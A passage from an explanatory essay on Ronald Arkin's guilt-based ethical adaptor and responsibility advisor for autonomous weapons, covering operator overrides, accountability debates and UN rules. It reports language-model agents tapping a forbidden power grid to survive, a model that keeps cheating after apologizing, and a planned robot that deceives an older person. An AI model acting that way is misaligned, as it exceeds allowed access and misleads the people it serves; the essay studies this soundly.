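In this version, β comes from appraisals of the situation, the relevant norms, the other person and the act, along with a tendency to support that person. The factor a depends on how necessary an empathic response is. The 2014 paper presents the project's goals and methods rather than results, and it leaves open how to score a patient's embarrassment. That is much harder than checking a casualty count, however crude the count, especially when the disease has hidden the usual signs.

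By 2019 Arkin wanted moral emotions to help a robot choose between ethical theories. He and his colleagues planned a robot that would get recommendations from Kant's ethics, which rests on absolute duties; utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest good; and W. D. Ross's list of duties that can outweigh one another. A selection mechanism would pick one recommendation based on the situation and the moral emotions of those involved. The test cases were a game in which the robot might lose to a child on purpose, and a pill-sorting task in which it might deceive an older person to reduce frustration. The group planned to survey 100 to 200 people on what the robot should do, and to have ethics experts derive an answer from each theory. Penn State was preparing a Pepper robot for the experiments, and Georgia Tech was preparing the smaller Nao and Milo robots.

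This gives emotion much more power than the adaptor did. V_guilt can only restrict a robot, so a badly chosen value at worst restrains it too little and never permits an attack that the rules forbid. In the 2019 design, a misread emotion could lead the robot to deceive someone it should have told the truth. Arkin also acknowledges the risk that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to machines and lose touch with reality.

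### Guilt in other artificial agents

Pereira and colleagues studied whether guilt can survive among competing agents, starting from a battlefield robot, recognizably Arkin's, that has a guilt threshold. They modeled 100 agents that played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas and tended to copy those that scored well. Some agents never felt guilt. Others incurred a "guilt cost" whenever they cheated, and some of those then switched to cooperation.

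When guilt did not depend on the partner's conduct, guiltless cheats took over the population completely at all three guilt penalties tested (0.5, 1.1 and 10). Pereira and colleagues then made agents feel guilty only towards partners who had cooperated or shown guilt themselves. With a penalty of 1.1, agents that cheated once, felt guilty and reformed dominated the population 67% of the time. At 10, the penalty was so high that the guiltless cheats won again. At 0.5, it was so low that agents could accept it and keep cheating.

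Pereira and colleagues give war as an example of a situation where guilt towards someone who is trying to harm you makes no sense. Arkin's robot differs because its guilt concerns civilians, not the enemy, but the enemy could still exploit it. Fighters who secretly move families next to likely targets can make the robot's forecasts wrong, which raises V_guilt and disarms the robot. The designers could prevent this by discounting such deaths, but the families would then lose protection because of what the fighters did.

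Cimpeanu and colleagues found that when agents interact only with their neighbors in a network, guilt survives over a wider range of costs, even in agents that ignore what others feel. Guilt-prone agents in these networks form clusters that protect them from cheats. An armed robot facing an enemy has no such cluster around it.

More recent experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) tests them as agents that need power to keep running, and gives some of them a simulated hormone, cortisol, to represent guilt. In sample transcripts, agents under pressure tapped a forbidden power grid. One with high cortisol then invited the others to a discussion. Another tried to give away some of its own power as compensation, but was in the wrong place for the transfer to work. Agents without the hormone made no such attempts. The cortisol level therefore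 led to efforts at repair, which Arkin's adaptor lacks. The agents also wrote that they felt "immense guilt", but a model that has learned from human writing can produce those words without any feeling.

A language model's expressions of regret are a poor guide to what it does next. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, collected 8,640 records of Prisoner's Dilemma games in which four commercial models each played against a copy of themselves. They told each pair how the previous round had gone, let both agents apologize, and then had them choose whether to cooperate. In 480 of the games, an agent that apologized could also take on some of its partner's penalty. Claude Opus 4.8 apologized even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologized after its partner had cheated it, then kept cheating even when the partner cooperated. After one agent had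 cheated the other, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for the other two models.

Ufeoshi and colleagues studied apologies and compensation, not an internal guilt variable, so their results do not test Arkin's formula. They do show one advantage of his design: although his robot never apologizes, once V_guilt passes a weapon's threshold, it cannot fire that weapon again during the mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

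## How the responsibility advisor makes people answerable

An operator who overrides the ethical adaptor and rearms a robot has to accept responsibility for doing so. The responsibility advisor is the interface that prompts for this acceptance, and it prompts for another before every mission. Arkin designed it in response to the objection that when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

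In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that an army fights justly only if someone can bear responsibility for the wrongful deaths it causes. The programmers are poor candidates because they did not pick the target and may have warned the army that the robot could make mistakes. The commanding officer could not predict or control the robot's choice, so blaming the officer would be unjust to the officer and the victims. The robot cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical.

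Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* is about machines that learn. If a machine's behavior depends on what it has learned in use, its operator may be unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do. It is then unfair to hold the operator responsible, and no one else is an obvious replacement. Matthias makes an exception for machines that store their knowledge as readable facts and rules, because people can check and correct those.

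In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think an army can arrange this in advance. Named people explicitly accept responsibility before the robot is used. The robot's rules are in a form people can inspect, and learning never changes them during a mission. If reflection after one mission adds a prohibition, the advisor explains it to the operator before the next. Arkin and colleagues also point out that cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun, which defends ships automatically, already fire with some autonomy, and that people do not generally consider them unethical.

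The robot may attack only when it is obligated to. This rule also helps make people answerable, because every lawful attack can be traced to an order that somebody wrote and an operator accepted.

This is an incomplete reply to Matthias. Arkin and colleagues exclude opaque machine learning only from the ethical components, which do not include the target-recognition software. If the robot uses a neural network to estimate how likely it is that someone is a combatant, the operator can read every rule and still be unable to predict when the robot will mistake a shovel for a rifle.

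### From login to typed name

People accept responsibility, or have their authority checked, at four points in the design:

- **Authorizing a mission.** Someone approves the robot's use for a particular task.
- **Overriding the robot.** The people who reverse its permission-to-fire answer for the result.
- **Writing the constraint set.** One person writes the rules of engagement and another translates them into a form that the robot can use. Both are responsible for their part.
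- **Checking who is in charge.** Only military personnel may operate the robot, because civilians have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

The operator accepts a rule's plain description, but the robot acts on a logical formula translated from it. If the rule's author meant "within 500 meters of a mosque" and the translator entered 50, the operator has accepted a rule that the robot does not follow. For this reason, Arkin and colleagues want armies to verify and test the translations.

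Their prototype runs inside MissionLab, the software that they also used to simulate the adaptor. It takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training. A server standing in for the US military's information network verifies them.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a library of missions that a commander has already approved.
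3. The advisor displays the mission's obligations in plain text, one at a time. The operator ticks a box for each and then sees news reports of comparable cases, with the Laws of War that applied.
4. The advisor does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility. The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the ethical governor.

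The full design also calls for the advisor to explain why the mission is militarily necessary, how the robot decides who is a combatant, and how it works out a proportionate response. It includes expert ethicists' opinions on similar past missions, which the operator must confirm having read. The screen in step 4 leaves out prohibitions that have not changed since training, so the operator has to remember them.

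### Overriding the robot

A single operator can stop the robot immediately from the console, but permitting an attack that the governor has blocked requires two authorized people. Each must send a separate validated message, in the correct order, and neither message may come from the robot's launch platform. The two should ideally be the operator and the operator's immediate superior, though this makes them only weakly independent, since the superior may be the person who wants the attack.

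Before an operator's override takes effect, the advisor lists each prohibition that the attack may violate. The operator can ask for more explanation, down to the relevant Laws of War, and must check off each violation. The advisor then sends a record to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues expect operators to think harder about an override if they know this record will be sent. They also recommend a "two-trigger" pull, in which the operator sees a final warning and has to confirm the shot.

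The case for allowing such an override comes from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. Walzer thinks that a leader facing imminent catastrophe may have no choice but to violate the Laws of War, but that the victims keep their rights and the leader must bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues would never leave this decision to a robot. If people override the robot, Arkin and colleagues treat it as an extension of those people, who take full responsibility. Even so, they generally advise against letting people authorize forbidden fire, and say it may be wise to leave the option out altogether, in which case the robot could err only by failing to shoot.

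The software combines the governor's decision with the operator's as follows.

| Governor's permission-to-fire | Override | Final permission-to-fire | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False | Off | False | The robot holds its fire. |
| False | On | True | The operator permits an attack that the governor blocked. |
| True | Off | True | The robot can carry out its obligation to attack. |
| True | On | False | The operator stops the attack. |

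Logicians call this rule "exclusive or". The final value is true if either the governor permits fire or the override is on, but not both. The override therefore reverses the governor's decision rather than giving a fixed order to fire or stop, which is dangerous if the governor changes its decision.

Suppose the governor permits an attack on a parked truck, but an operator thinks something looks wrong and turns on the override, so the robot doesn't fire. A school bus then pulls up beside the truck, a prohibition applies, and the governor's value changes to false. If the override is still on, the final value becomes true, and the robot may fire at the truck with the bus next to it. The operator was trying to prevent an attack, but has alone given a permission that should have required two people.

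Arkin and colleagues also let the operator remove an obligation when stopping an attack. This could backfire if an override is still on. With no obligation left, the governor's value becomes false, and the override turns it back to true.

Tying each override to one situation avoids the problem. The operator's stop would expire when the governor's decision changed, and the governor's own refusal would then protect the bus. But the operator might have to stop the robot again after the bus drove away. Two separate controls would be safer:

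permission-to-fire = (no one has ordered a stop) AND (the governor permits fire OR two people have authorized it)

Under this rule, the governor cannot cancel a stop order. The 2009 design does not specify how long an override lasts.

### What the group built and tested

Arkin and colleagues describe the advisor as partially implemented, and they report implementing only the five steps before a mission. The design also lets authorities review records of any overrides after a mission, and it includes the ethical adaptor's after-action review. The automatic notice to lawyers covers only overrides, so no notice goes out if a robot misidentifies civilians and kills them without an override. In such a case, the advisor supplies only a typed name and a list of accepted rules.

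The group tested the prototype in 2009 with an experimenter who posed as a new user, logged in and tried to set up two missions. Both were based on real events. In the first, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery, like a gathering that US forces declined to bomb in 2006. The advisor correctly notified the user that the mission required attacks on enemy fighters but that attacks near cultural property were forbidden.

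The second mission was based on video of an Apache helicopter firing on three insurgents who were planting a bomb. The helicopter killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. For a drone on a similar mission, the advisor correctly displayed the user's duties towards prisoners and under the Laws of War.

The test showed that the software could retrieve and display the right rules, but not whether the advice changes anyone's decisions, because the only user was an experimenter and there was no comparison with an unadvised user. A pilot ordered to shoot a wounded man might already know that it is illegal. Arkin and colleagues announced experiments on whether advised users obey the Laws of War more often than unadvised ones. The project's final report, from September 2009, lists no such study among its publications.

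### Whether a checkbox makes blame fair

Arkin reported that 40% of respondents to the Army project's survey held an autonomous robot itself responsible for its lethal errors to a significant or very significant extent, though they blamed robots the least of all the parties. Respondents also thought that the robot and its maker should take more of the responsibility as control moved away from the soldier. They blamed the designer 31% less for the mistakes of a robot under a soldier's direct control than for those of an autonomous one. In the advisor's five steps, the operator types a name, but the maker doesn't sign anything.

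In the sample, which was mostly young and Western, 59% thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. Arkin and colleagues agree that it should refuse, but the override means that it can do so only until two people insist.

Blame is usually fair only if a person knew, or should have known, what might happen and had some control over it. The advisor helps the operator know what the robot is supposed to do by presenting its rules. The operator in the cemetery mission knows that the robot must not attack in a cemetery, but not how often it fails to recognize one. Ticking boxes is also weak evidence that the operator understands the rules. Someone who has approved the same mission forty times may click through the screens without reading them.

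The operator's control is also limited. The operator can decline to launch the robot, but a commander has already approved the mission and may not welcome a refusal. After launch, the operator can stop an attack only if they are watching and have enough time. That may be realistic when one person supervises one slow robot, but hardly when they supervise twenty fast ones.

Accepting responsibility in advance can still be worthwhile despite both problems. An artillery officer doesn't know where each shell will land, but does know from test firings how widely the shells scatter. If the officer orders fire close to a school, it is fair to blame the officer for a shell that hits it. An operator could likewise accept responsibility for a robot's errors if someone had measured how often it makes them and told the operator. Arkin's advisor displays rules and past cases, but the published steps do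 not include error rates, so the advisor makes it easy to find a responsible person without settling whether it is fair to blame them.

Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, sets a higher standard. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control over the weapon. A signature before launch gives no control over what happens afterwards. Bell (2025), writing as a US Army War College fellow, found weakened human control and accountability problems in three older cases: unrestricted submarine warfare, antipersonnel landmines and "signature" drone strikes, which target people because of their patterns of behavior. Armed forces authorized all three, so having someone in charge does not guarantee that anyone will answer for the deaths.

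*An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* argues that these weapons can improve the ethical use of force if their designers include suitable control measures and experienced operators know the law well. This depends heavily on the quality of the operators' training, but the advisor's login checks only the date of that training.

### Scoring a weapon before deployment

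Arkin's later work could supply some of the missing knowledge. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a score for how ready a weapon is to act legally and ethically in a given kind of mission. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the work, and two of the four authors work at the arms company Lockheed Martin. The paper is undated but probably appeared in 2025 or later, because its latest reference is to a meeting in May 2024 and its contract number points to the 2025 fiscal year.

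The score combines how ethically difficult the mission is, what the weapon's design and test records indicate about its abilities, and how the weapon behaves in many simulated versions of the mission. In one example, a drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. To organize the evidence, Arkin and colleagues start from the claim that the weapon acts ethically and divide it into smaller claims until they can check some directly in simulation.

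The result is a number, sometimes followed by letters. For the principle of responsibility, 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers indicate percentage improvements over that minimum. An A after the number stands for "double intention", Walzer's requirement that soldiers actively try to reduce civilian casualties and make some sacrifice to do so. The system has similar scores for the Defense Department's other principles for responsible AI.

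The readiness score is meant to help commanders and operators decide whether to send a robot at all. It does not use the guilt variable, V_guilt, which restricts a robot after it has caused harm. The operator would learn far more from a good score on the responsibility advisor's final screen than from a list of rules. But Arkin and colleagues report no scores for any real weapon, and they describe their example of the evidence structure as under development. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticizes opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. A readiness score should not be treated as one either, because a drone that does well against convoys in open desert may do badly in a town.

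### Human responsibility in current rules

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so it could allow a robot like Arkin's.

A UN group of government experts spent three years on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), rules out transferring responsibility to machines and requires a human chain of command. The *Rolling text* also calls on states to provide understandable interfaces and to train people in what the weapons can and cannot do, which is close to the purpose of the responsibility advisor. Another clause would bar a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. A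 strict reader might apply that clause to Arkin's ethical adaptor when it disables bombs halfway through a mission, even though the change only reduces force.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, their chair lists a requirement for control and human judgment, a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects, and measures on responsibility and accountability. Shortly before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that in its view the text created no new legal obligations and did not call for constant direct human control.

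The treaty conference that received the report ended on November 21. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that nations agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference therefore gave armies no new legal duty to build anything like the responsibility advisor.
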